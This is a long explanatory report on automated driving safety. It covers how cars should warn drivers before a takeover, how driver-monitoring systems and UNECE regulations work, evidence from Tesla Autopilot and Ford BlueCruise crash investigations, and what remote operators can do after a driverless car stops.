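A continuous display of the system's confidence in its ability to drive lets drivers anticipate a handover. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested one in 2013 with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less. In another 2013 simulator experiment, Johannes Beller and colleagues displayed a symbol when the automation was uncertain. The symbol gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed, but unlike in Helldin's study, it increased their trust in the automation.

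The aim is for drivers to trust the car only when it is reliable, so the opposite results for trust are less of a problem than they seem. A bigger limitation is that a confidence display can't reveal a mistake in perception that the car is confident about, and will reassure drivers when they most need to be alert.

Wang and colleagues tested a way around this by projecting information onto the road view of 48 drivers supervising a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver experienced six silent failures, in which the car gave no warning. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line for its planned path, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. In a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the green line might run through the pedestrian, and the driver had to spot the mismatch.

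Drivers who saw only the boxes reported greater awareness than those who saw both displays or neither. Showing the planned path raised trust instead. That is worrying in a car that is about to fail, because *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, found that drivers with higher trust in automation paid less attention to monitoring.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. Their statistics are consistent with this, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard. With only 12 people per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Darkness had a far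 larger effect than any display, cutting the odds of a successful takeover to about a fifteenth of the daytime odds.

Boxes around detected objects are still worth testing in real cars, with as little else on the windscreen as possible. But in the glare case, a driver looking into the sun may not see the stationary car either, and so wouldn't notice that its box was missing.

### Forces through the steering wheel

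A car can inform a driver through the steering wheel if the driver is holding it. In 2015 Petermeijer and colleagues tested two kinds of steering guidance on 32 drivers in a simulator. One continuously nudged the wheel towards the centre of the lane, and the other did so only when the car had strayed more than half a metre from it. Both prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, drivers steered worse for a short time. Switching off the other kind did not have this effect.

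Continuous forces therefore suit a car that can withdraw them gradually. UNECE requires a Level 2 system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support if the system reaches one of its limits and the car starts to drift across a lane marking. It also caps the force a driver needs to override the steering at 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. For a Level 3 driver, whose hands may be off the wheel, a vibrating seat makes more sense.

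### How, why or both

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied how a car should explain its actions. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre simulated course, steering a car that braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and a fourth heard nothing.

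Drivers preferred to hear only the reason for the car's action. Messages that gave a reason also made them more likely to accept the system, which the researchers measured by asking whether the car seemed intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. The message that combined the action and the reason produced the most negative feelings but the safest driving. Students who heard both ran over the edge of the road an average of 1.06 times, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking".

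Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers passive because it implied that the car was in charge. They attribute drivers' dislike of the longer message to the effort of processing the car's action and the reason for it at the same time. They recommend giving both in critical situations and only the reason at other times.

The experiment is weak evidence for that recommendation. Of six driving measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, only road-edge excursions differed significantly. If the messages had no effect, at least one of six independent measures would still pass a 1% significance test about 6% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶). The reported statistics also don't show that the combined message is safer than the reason alone, which is the comparison a designer most needs. All the drivers were under 28, and they were driving manually with emergency braking,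 not supervising a Level 2 system.

Still, the experiment shows that popularity is a poor test of a safety message. A manufacturer that chose between these messages by customer survey would have picked "Obstacle ahead" without learning how people drove with each message.

### Spoken assistants

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, let a car hold a conversation instead of playing recorded phrases, which makes it easier for the car to say too much. Hamid, Li and Liang had 41 people ride in the front passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car in virtual reality. On one set of rides, a voice announced every event immediately. On the other, the voice spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone.

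Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate, felt much less interrupted, and trusted it just as much. This suggests that a car can leave out routine announcements with little downside. But the researchers had decided in advance when the voice should speak, so the experiment doesn't show that a car could choose those moments well. The participants also weren't responsible for driving. A Level 2 driver shouldn't be absorbed in a phone, and a Level 3 takeover request can't wait for a convenient pause.

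Bond and colleagues tested a ChatGPT-based assistant with 40 people driving a simulator manually. Each person drove with the assistant, with a voice that only made scripted sympathetic remarks after events such as a car cutting in, and with no voice. Their speed changes and lane position varied least when they could talk to ChatGPT, and 25 of the 39 drivers who gave a valid answer liked the assistant best.

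Bond and colleagues see this as evidence that such assistants could make driving safer, but steadier driving isn't necessarily safer. Other researchers have often found that drivers doing a purely mental task keep their lane more steadily but respond more slowly to hazards. The experiment included no automation or failures, so it provides no evidence about takeovers. A chatting assistant may be useful against passive fatigue on an empty motorway, provided it stops talking as soon as the driver needs to step in.

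*Driver Assistant* instead proposes using a language model to persuade Level 3 drivers to adjust what they are doing before the car needs them to take over. One interviewed driver thought moderate distraction was acceptable on a clear road but not among many pedestrians and vehicles. Interviewees also disliked the idea of being woken abruptly to take over. Adapting messages this way makes sense if the car can judge the driver's state correctly, which the next section covers. If it can't, it should assume the driver is busy and use the stronger signal.

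### When alarms are often wrong

People respond more often to alarms that are more often right. In laboratory experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The table applies this pattern to the three hypothetical monitors described earlier, over 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them degraded.

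| Monitor | Degraded minutes detected | Share of alarms that are real | Real alarms the driver acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 9% | 9 |
| Stricter threshold | 90 | 47% | 43 |
| Two independent monitors that must agree | 98 | 91% | 89 |

The stricter monitor misses more failures, yet the driver acts on almost five times as many. Real drivers may do better, because they can look at the road to check whether an alarm is justified. But each check requires a glance, and a driver can't see whether a camera is working.

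Stephen Dixon and colleagues found in 2007 that false alarms made people slower to respond to alarms and less willing to rely on the system when no alarm sounded. When the system missed an event, this mainly affected how much people relied on it when no alarm sounded.

Drivers' trust in an alarm also depends on whether they can see a reason for it. In a 2007 simulator study by Monica Lees and John Lee, drivers lost trust in collision warnings that seemed random. Warnings about situations that looked risky but turned out to be harmless increased trust and made drivers more likely to respond to later warnings. If a car adds "low sun" to an alert, the driver can check the reason, so the alert may seem reasonable even if the camera keeps working.

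Drivers can often switch off a warning that irritates them. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, checked Hondas brought in for servicing, only about a third had lane-departure warning turned on, while nearly all had forward-collision warning on. Lane warnings sound much more often, frequently when the driver is drifting on purpose, so drivers may turn them off even if they are always accurate.

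### What Regulation 171 requires

UNECE requires the messages of Level 2 systems to be unambiguous and timely, and lets manufacturers deliver them by sight, sound or touch, alone or in an appropriate combination. If several messages coincide, the system must rank them by urgency, with safety-relevant ones first. Manufacturers must list and explain every message in the documents they give the approval authority. These clauses don't limit the number of messages or the driver's workload, so a car that ranks its messages correctly could still produce too many.

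The original 2024 text also covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, such as a lane change. Where possible, the system should notify the driver at least 3 seconds beforehand. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in that time, and a driver who takes the average Level 2 time of 2.14 seconds to intervene has less than a second left before the manoeuvre starts.

That text left the detailed rules for such manoeuvres blank, and UNECE adopted a supplement removing references to the manoeuvres so that nobody would misread the regulation as allowing them. The 01 series of amendments contains provisions for them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The broader 02 series, which a working party had backed in January 2026, was adopted that June (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026)). As cars start more manoeuvres without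 the driver's prior approval, the notice becomes the driver's main chance to object.

### Messages for the glare case

The evidence supports giving the driver at most three messages in sequence as the car approaches the bend at 30 metres per second. Their wording differs between the two kinds of car because the driver has different duties in each.

| Stage | When | Level 2 car | Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|---|
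| Prepare | About 15 seconds (450 metres) before the bend | Yellow symbol, soft chime, "Low sun ahead, watch the road" | Yellow symbol, soft chime, "Low sun ahead, get ready to drive" |
| Act | As soon as the car detects that the camera is blinded | Red symbol, sharp tone, vibrating wheel, "Take over" | Red symbol, sharp tone, vibrating seat, "Take over" |
| Escalate | No response after 2 seconds (Level 2) or 4 seconds (Level 3) | The same message, louder and stronger | The same message, louder and stronger |

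The early message gives drivers a reason while they can still take it in. Drivers in Koo and colleagues' experiment preferred messages that gave a reason. A soft signal is enough because nothing has failed yet. False alarms should be tolerable on this road because most alarms are real when the car is heading towards a setting sun. A Level 3 car should skip the early message if its system predicts that it can cope, or the driver will learn to ignore the message. The car should slow down whether or not it gives the message.

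The second message is an instruction to take over, because time is short and taking over is right whatever the camera has missed. The car delivers it through three senses to get the fastest response. The wording must be brief, because at about three words a second, a ten-word explanation takes more than three seconds, during which the car travels 100 metres. The driver has already heard the reason, so the two messages together contain both parts of Koo and colleagues' combined message. Whether splitting them preserves the safety benefit is untested. Navigation, phone calls and any spoken assistant should go quiet until the driver is in steady control.

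If the driver doesn't respond, the car repeats the instruction more forcefully instead of adding new information. Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to escalate a takeover request within four seconds. A Level 2 car may drift out of its lane sooner than that, so it should escalate earlier, at about the average Level 2 takeover time, and keep steering as well as it can in the meantime. If the driver still doesn't respond, another message is unlikely to help, and the car should begin its automatic stop.

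If the software never detects the glare, the car won't give the second and third messages. It can still give the first, because it can work that out from a map, the time and its heading, without using the camera.

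## How does a car check that the driver is supervising, and does it work?

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is watching the road and able to act. Level 2 cars need one because they rely on the driver to notice what the software misses, and drivers pay less attention as the software improves. The system can measure where the driver's hands are and where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic ahead. Most disagreement about driver monitoring is about how much this limitation matters.

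### Hands, head and eyes

The older method uses a torque sensor to measure how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. A hand that pulls down on the side of the wheel with a force of 2 newtons, 19 centimetres from the centre, applies 0.38 newton metres of torque (2 × 0.19). The same hand resting at the top of the wheel applies almost no torque, so the car may prompt attentive drivers to hold the wheel when they already are. Capacitive sensors avoid this by detecting the electrical effect of a hand on the rim. Neither sensor measures where the driver is looking.

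In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reported on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. The driver had used Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board concluded that steering torque is a poor measure of engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

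The newer method uses a camera facing the driver, with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates head direction from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and gaze from the pupils and the reflections on the eyes. It then works out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, the dashboard or their lap. Head direction is easier to measure than gaze, but it can miss a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head. Gaze estimates are more informative but imprecise. An error of 5 degrees shifts the estimated point by about 6 centimetres on a dashboard 70 centimetres away (0.7 × tan 5°), which is enough to confuse the top of the instrument panel with the road just above it.

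The camera can also measure slow blinks and closed eyes, which suggest drowsiness. Sunglasses and strong sunlight make all of these measurements harder. In the glare case, the low sun that blinds the forward camera also shines on the driver's face, so the car may lose track of the driver's gaze when it most depends on the driver. UNECE lets a Level 2 system use head position when it can't determine gaze. If the system temporarily can't assess where the driver is looking at all, it must not steer the car out of its lane, but it may continue to assist.

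Drivers have deliberately defeated both kinds of check. In 2021 engineers at Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, got a Tesla to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. Camera systems are generally harder to fool. When the American Automobile Association tested four cars in 2022, those with driver-facing cameras warned inattentive drivers much sooner than those that monitored the steering wheel.

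Such cameras are becoming standard in Europe, even in cars without Level 2 systems. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the EU must warn distracted drivers, according to Shu's *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026). The UN has adopted a regulation based on the EU's rules, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

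A camera that films the driver's face on every trip could also reveal a lot about the driver to insurers, employers or the police. EU law requires distraction and drowsiness monitors to process their data inside the car, keep no more than they need and give third parties no access. UNECE requires manufacturers to explain how they manage privacy in Level 2 systems. Strict deletion could hinder investigators, who may need to know where a driver was looking before a crash. A sensible compromise would be to keep only the gaze measurements, without video, from about the last 30 seconds before a collision.

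### From the first request to an automatic stop

The original text of UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets deadlines for a car to respond when its driver looks away. The deadlines apply above 10 km/h. The table shows how far a car travels within each deadline at 30 metres per second.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the system must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
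| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 s | Escalate the request, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control without assistance | 390 m |
| 18 s | Begin an automatic stop | 540 m |

UNECE calls the last step a driver unavailability response. If the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops 25.5 seconds and about 650 metres after the driver looked away. On a motorway, a system that already has a feature that proposes or starts lane changes must be able to change lanes towards the slow lane or hard shoulder during this stop. Otherwise, the system may stop the car in its lane, with the dangers that the two freeway crashes in Florida and Arizona illustrate.

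A separate sequence starts when the driver lets go of the wheel. The first request to hold it again must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the system can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. The system must escalate within another 10 seconds and begin the automatic stop no more than 10 seconds after that. At its slowest, this sequence takes 30 seconds, during which the car travels 900 metres. Manufacturers may skip stages or act sooner in either sequence.

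Mütze points out that five seconds is 2.5 times as long as experts consider it safe to look away. The EU's distraction rules are stricter in one respect, since they require a warning after 3.5 seconds if a driver looks down while driving faster than 50 km/h, even when steering manually. In the glare case, if the car's wheels straighten on the bend, the car reaches the lane marking 3.6 seconds before the first request is due, so the request comes too late to help a driver who is looking away when the system fails. It helps by making such glances rarer and shorter.

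The deadlines also depend on what counts as looking away. The manufacturer decides which areas, such as the mirrors, are relevant to driving, but UNECE excludes the dashboard. A driver counts as attentive again after looking at a relevant area for a set time of at least 0.2 seconds. Because a very brief glance at the road could otherwise reset the deadline, manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which publishes European crash-safety ratings, includes a measurement of how long drivers must look back at the road before the car resets its count of repeated glances.

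A Level 3 car also monitors the driver, but only to check that someone is available to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, the system must detect at least two signs of availability in any 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it can't, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Someone reading a message would pass this check, and should, because they have no duty to watch the road.

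### Locking out inattentive drivers

A lockout makes the assistance unavailable to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. The original Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to lock the driver out until the car is next started, at least if the system has begun more than one automatic stop. A driver could therefore ignore every warning for 18 seconds, be brought to a stop, and use the system again on the same trip.

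UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) is stricter about what triggers a lockout. A single automatic stop would be enough, as would two orders to take control or three escalated requests within 30 minutes. The lockout would last at least 30 minutes of driving time, so restarting the car wouldn't clear it, and the car would ask the driver to read about how the system works. On a long trip, however, 30 minutes may be shorter than the original penalty. UNECE's member countries changed some of the proposal before adopting it.

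The prospect of being locked out of the system gives drivers a reason to respond to warnings, but a driver who misses the warnings because they are falling asleep then has to steer without help. Regulation 171 reduces this danger by requiring every car with a Level 2 system to have automatic emergency braking and either a lane-departure warning or a function that prevents lane departures. A lockout should leave these features switched on.

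### Taking the hands off the wheel

The original regulation left blank the clauses that would have allowed hands-off driving. The first major revision, called the 01 series, lets manufacturers design systems that don't ask for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On 26 September 2025, it became binding on countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). The car must show clearly whether these requests are currently suspended, but UNECE proposed that the display should not actively encourage drivers to let go.

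Some hands-off systems had reached European roads earlier. In 2024, as Mütze notes, the EU exempted Ford and BMW from rules that required drivers to hold the wheel. (A later section covers the European approval of Tesla's system.)

The 02 series, which the responsible UN committee adopted in June 2026, goes further. It allows hands-off driving on motorways even during manoeuvres the car starts itself, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). GlobalAutoRegs lists no date for its entry into force. The 01 series became binding six months after the UN formally notified member countries, so a similar timetable would bring the 02 series into force around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A late change to the text set 1 September 2029 as a cut-off for accepting some type approvals, presumably those granted under earlier versions (GlobalAutoRegs).

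A third set of changes, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend the 01 series to permit hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no level crossings or junctions. The car would have to verify the type of road for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and ask for hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before the highway-like road ends. If the driver looked at the dashboard, the car could treat them as attentive for no more than 3 seconds.

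At 30 metres per second, a car travels 210 metres in those 7 seconds. That is a reasonable allowance for a change that a map can predict, but it doesn't help if the steering fails without warning.

In May 2026 the working party sent this third set of changes to a vote scheduled for November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's expert objected that the new road category was incompatible with China's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring.

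In January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before the group extended them. The chair of the task force replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in earlier versions (GlobalAutoRegs), which didn't answer the question. The working party's chair said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Regulators were therefore allowing drivers to do more before they had good evidence of how well the existing checks worked.

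ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gives guidance on monitoring drivers in both hands-on and hands-off Level 2 systems, but it is too general to determine how long a driver can safely look away.

### The Autopilot recall

The best field evidence comes from the United States, where Tesla's Autopilot relied mainly on steering torque for years. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. When it upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it had detailed data on 11 such crashes. In all 11, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, and no driver had tried to avoid the crash between five and two seconds beforehand. Nine drivers had received no visual or audible reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four had received none since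 last switching Autopilot on.

These drivers had therefore mostly complied with the system's check and still hit a vehicle that an attentive driver would have seen. Where video was available, the emergency scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds, or 240 metres at 30 metres per second. Eleven crashes are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that drivers could pass the check without supervising.

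NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes by the time it closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half of them for reasons such as insufficient data. Of the remaining 467, it classified 211 as crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's check on driver engagement was too weak for how much the system let drivers do. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

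Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering off controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA opened another case on the day it closed the first, to examine whether the recall had worked. It cited crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own early tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The following month, NHTSA told Tesla that it knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars.

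Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't show whether the update reduced the crash rate. To find out, NHTSA would need to know how far cars were driven with Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update, and Tesla holds that information. NHTSA had published no conclusion by late 2025. The opt-in is a legitimate concern whatever the crash rate, because the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose one.

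### Ratings, and how drivers adapt

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one (from Lexus) acceptable and none good. To do well, a system had to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, slow the car if the driver didn't respond, and be unavailable when the driver's seat belt was unfastened or certain safety features were off.

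These ratings measure design against the Institute's own criteria. They show that most manufacturers had omitted safeguards that at least one competitor already offered, but they don't establish that a car with a better rating crashes less.

Later that year, the Institute published a study of how people respond to such safeguards over time. Fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla equipped with it for about a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with the system engaged. They triggered 3,858 attention alerts, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, presumably without applying enough torque for the car to detect the hand.

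The drivers typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and alerts that escalated beyond the first stage became much rarer after the first week. Drivers had learned to respond to the alerts, but also how little the system required of them. The Institute found that they were adapting to the timing of the alerts and fitting other activities in between.

The sample was small and the car used a torque sensor, so the study is a poor guide to how people adapt to cameras. Its main lesson should still apply, though. If a manufacturer reports fewer escalated warnings, drivers have become better at satisfying the monitor, but they may not be watching the road more. To find out whether they are, researchers have to record drivers' behaviour independently of the monitor. In a study by Dunn and colleagues, which Mütze cites, drivers used to assistance systems were almost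 twice as likely to be distracted with the systems active as when driving manually.

### The BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a hands-off Level 2 system with a camera that tracks the driver's gaze and head, so it can detect when the driver looks away from the road, which a torque sensor cannot. The NTSB has investigated two fatal crashes, both at night, in which BlueCruise was active. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car in a freeway lane in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. The following month, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a freeway in Philadelphia, killing two people.

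The NTSB's preliminary findings established these circumstances but not whether the monitoring had failed. A driver might have looked away for less time than the system allowed, or looked ahead without recognising the danger. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. Mütze asks whether that driver relied too much on the system. A drunk driver may pass a gaze check by continuing to look at the road, even though alcohol slows reactions and impairs judgement.

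In a parallel investigation covering about 129,000 cars, NHTSA found that Ford had designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, to avoid false braking. At motorway speed, the design therefore relied mainly on the driver to avoid hitting a stopped car, although test-track experiments had found that people who look attentive may not act in that situation.

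### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

ETSC objects that a driver who looks at the road may be thinking about something else, and that current eye-tracking can't detect this. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A simple gaze monitor could even rate a driver who is staring ahead, deep in thought, as more attentive than one who is scanning the traffic properly.

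The strongest evidence for the objection comes from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, which Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed the responses of 76 of these drivers. Of those 76, 21 crashed into an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, and Victor and colleagues' gaze recordings showed that all 21 were looking at the object.

The experiments also tested reminders, which kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Some drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Neither of these usual remedies prevented the crashes, which Victor and colleagues attributed to drivers expecting the car to deal with the object.

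The 28% crash rate comes from only 76 drivers, so the true rate for similar people in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The rate may also be lower on ordinary roads. Volunteers on a test track might reasonably assume that nobody would let them hit anything, and they had been given no reason to doubt the system. Drivers whose own cars brake for shadows or drift in their lane every week have learned to be more careful. But manufacturers are trying to remove those errors, and removing them will make ordinary cars more like the one in the experiment.

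Supporters of monitoring can reply that it can be useful without detecting what a driver is thinking. Drivers can't react to a stopped car they aren't looking at, and long glances away from the road clearly increase crash risk. Victor and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because the reminders kept drivers looking ahead.

How much this helps depends on how often drivers crash even when they are watching the road. Suppose a Level 2 driver spends 10% of the time in long glances away and always crashes if the system fails during one. If 28% of drivers crash even when watching the road, as on the test track, then without monitoring 35% of system failures end in a crash (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.28). A gaze monitor that eliminated the long glances would reduce this to 28%, preventing only a fifth of the crashes. If just 3% of drivers crash when watching the road, the monitor would reduce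 crashes from about 13% of system failures to 3%, preventing about three-quarters of them.

Regulators are therefore justified in requiring driver monitoring, since it helps in both cases and the equipment is already going into every new European car. But they shouldn't relax other safeguards because the driver passes a gaze check. This matters most for hands-off systems, where gaze is the main evidence that anyone is supervising. Before allowing these systems on more roads, regulators should require manufacturers to show that drivers look ahead and that they intervene when the system makes a mistake.

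Better monitors may narrow the gap. The proposed changes to the 01 series would add an assessment of how the driver's gaze moves (GlobalAutoRegs), which could help detect someone staring ahead without checking the mirrors. It wouldn't have caught the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study, whose expectations were wrong even though they were looking at the right object. For them, the researchers recommended changing the assistance itself so that it either doesn't depend on the driver to avoid a crash or requires enough active driving that nobody could mistake the car for one that drives itself.

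## What can remote operators do after the car has stopped?

A Level 2 or Level 3 car has a driver on board who can deal with a stop. A driverless Level 4 car has only passengers, if anyone, so the company that runs it must send someone or help remotely. The EU calls a person who helps from outside the car a remote intervention operator. Some of these operators can only send the car guidance, while others can drive it.

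### Advice and driving

In remote advice, which engineers call remote assistance, the operator might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a path around a parked lorry, but the car's own system still steers and brakes. In remote driving, the operator controls the steering, brakes and accelerator in real time, often with a wheel and pedals at a desk. The two methods need different equipment and staff.

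| | Remote advice | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Enough to understand the scene and answer a question | A continuous, current view wherever the car may move |
| Delay | Seconds are acceptable if the car is waiting somewhere safe | Fractions of a second matter |
| Connection | Can drop out between requests | Must hold for as long as the car is moving |
| Staffing | One operator helps many cars in turn | One operator for each moving car |
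| If the link drops | The car's system keeps control and can pull over | Nobody is driving until something on board stops the car |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent limit for advice. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 9 metres at 30 metres per second, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Delays in both directions count, because the operator sees an old picture and the command then takes time to reach the car. Motional, a robotaxi developer, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 back. With those delays, a remote driver's response to an event would reach the car 380 milliseconds late, plus the driver's reaction time.

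The companies differ on whether remote operators can drive the vehicle or only give advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its operators can't drive them, and that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its robotaxi operators take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph.

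At Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, remote operators give the car advice. They also have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from the outer lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026. At 2 mph, the car takes about 22 seconds to move 20 metres. A vehicle approaching at 30 metres per second covers 670 metres in that time.

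All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo cites a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist. But Markey's office also describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an operator. One case doesn't establish how often this happens. The software can reject a path if its sensors detect something in the way, but when it requests help with a question it can't resolve, it has little to check the operator's answer against.

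### Stay, rejoin or limp

Most research on minimal risk manoeuvres ends when the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what happens next to a privately owned Level 4 car. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a manoeuvre, in three groups:

- failures and disturbances within the operational design domain, such as a power fault, a lost radio connection or flash ice
- reaching the limits of that domain, for example when the sensors no longer provide reliable information
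- events the designers didn't foresee, or foresaw in a milder form

The operator's options depend on why the car stopped. The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or "limp" it to a better place with reduced performance. If a fault has stopped the car in a motorway lane, staying there is dangerous, so the operator should check whether it can limp to the shoulder. But the connection might drop on the way, leaving the car in a worse position, or the fault might make it swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers may also have started steering around the car, assuming it won't move.

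If nothing is broken and the car has only reached a limit, the operator should immediately check whether it can continue. The operator usually has more time if the car is on the shoulder, and staying there may be safest even if the car is fit to drive, because rejoining fast traffic is risky. Stopping on a city street is less dangerous because the difference in speed between the stopped car and passing traffic is smaller.

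Suppose the car in the glare case is a driverless Level 4 car that has stopped on the hard shoulder. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to reach 30 metres per second. A vehicle travelling at that speed covers 450 metres in the same time. If the car pulls straight into the lane, it therefore needs a gap of more than 225 metres behind it, or approaching drivers will have to slow down. The car can enter a smaller gap if it builds up speed on the shoulder first, provided the shoulder is long and clear enough.

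The operator must also judge whether the glare has gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the stopped car's system is the operator's main source of data. An operator who opens the feed from the camera affected by the glare sees the same washed-out picture that caused the software to fail. A second camera facing another way, or the time of sunset, may be more useful.

To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their reasons. Each tree starts with a cause and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether backup power is available, leading to different outcomes. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits, which raises the question of whether someone should monitor such cars continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes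 with a partly defective driving system, which places an extra burden on the operator.

The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and they contain no probabilities. They are good evidence that the decisions are complicated, but they can't show which option is safest or how often operators would choose badly. Kröger and Brettin think errors are likely at first, because an operator who has had little to do may suddenly have to handle an unfamiliar emergency, much like the drivers in earlier sections.

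### Who may move a stopped car?

EU rules let a fully automated car leave its stopped state only after the system's self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This wording could allow the car to resume driving after self-checks alone, whereas the international standard for these stopping manoeuvres always requires human involvement first.

Kröger and Brettin compare the operator's role in the EU, Germany and Switzerland.

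| | EU | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the role | Remote intervention operator | Technical supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*) | Operator |
| Getting the car moving | The manufacturer's manual sets the procedure | The operator checks the manoeuvres the system proposes, and accepts or selects one | The same as in Germany |
| If the system has no workable proposal | Left to the manual | The operator suggests an alternative if the car requests one, and carries it out if the system accepts it | A driver at the scene has to move the car |

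The Swiss rule avoids the dangers of a poor connection but leaves the car where it is until someone arrives. The German rule is faster, but an operator may have to devise a manoeuvre while seeing the car's surroundings only through its sensors.

None of the three sets out in detail how to return a car to traffic. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing a car from the road when its fault persists, or for handling partial failures, such as the loss of the backup power supply in a car that still drives normally. A strict reading of the EU rule would keep that car where it stopped, even in a live lane, because the cause of the stop is still present. Regulators should at least allow the car to move a short distance to a safer place, under a speed limit and only if it can still stop itself.

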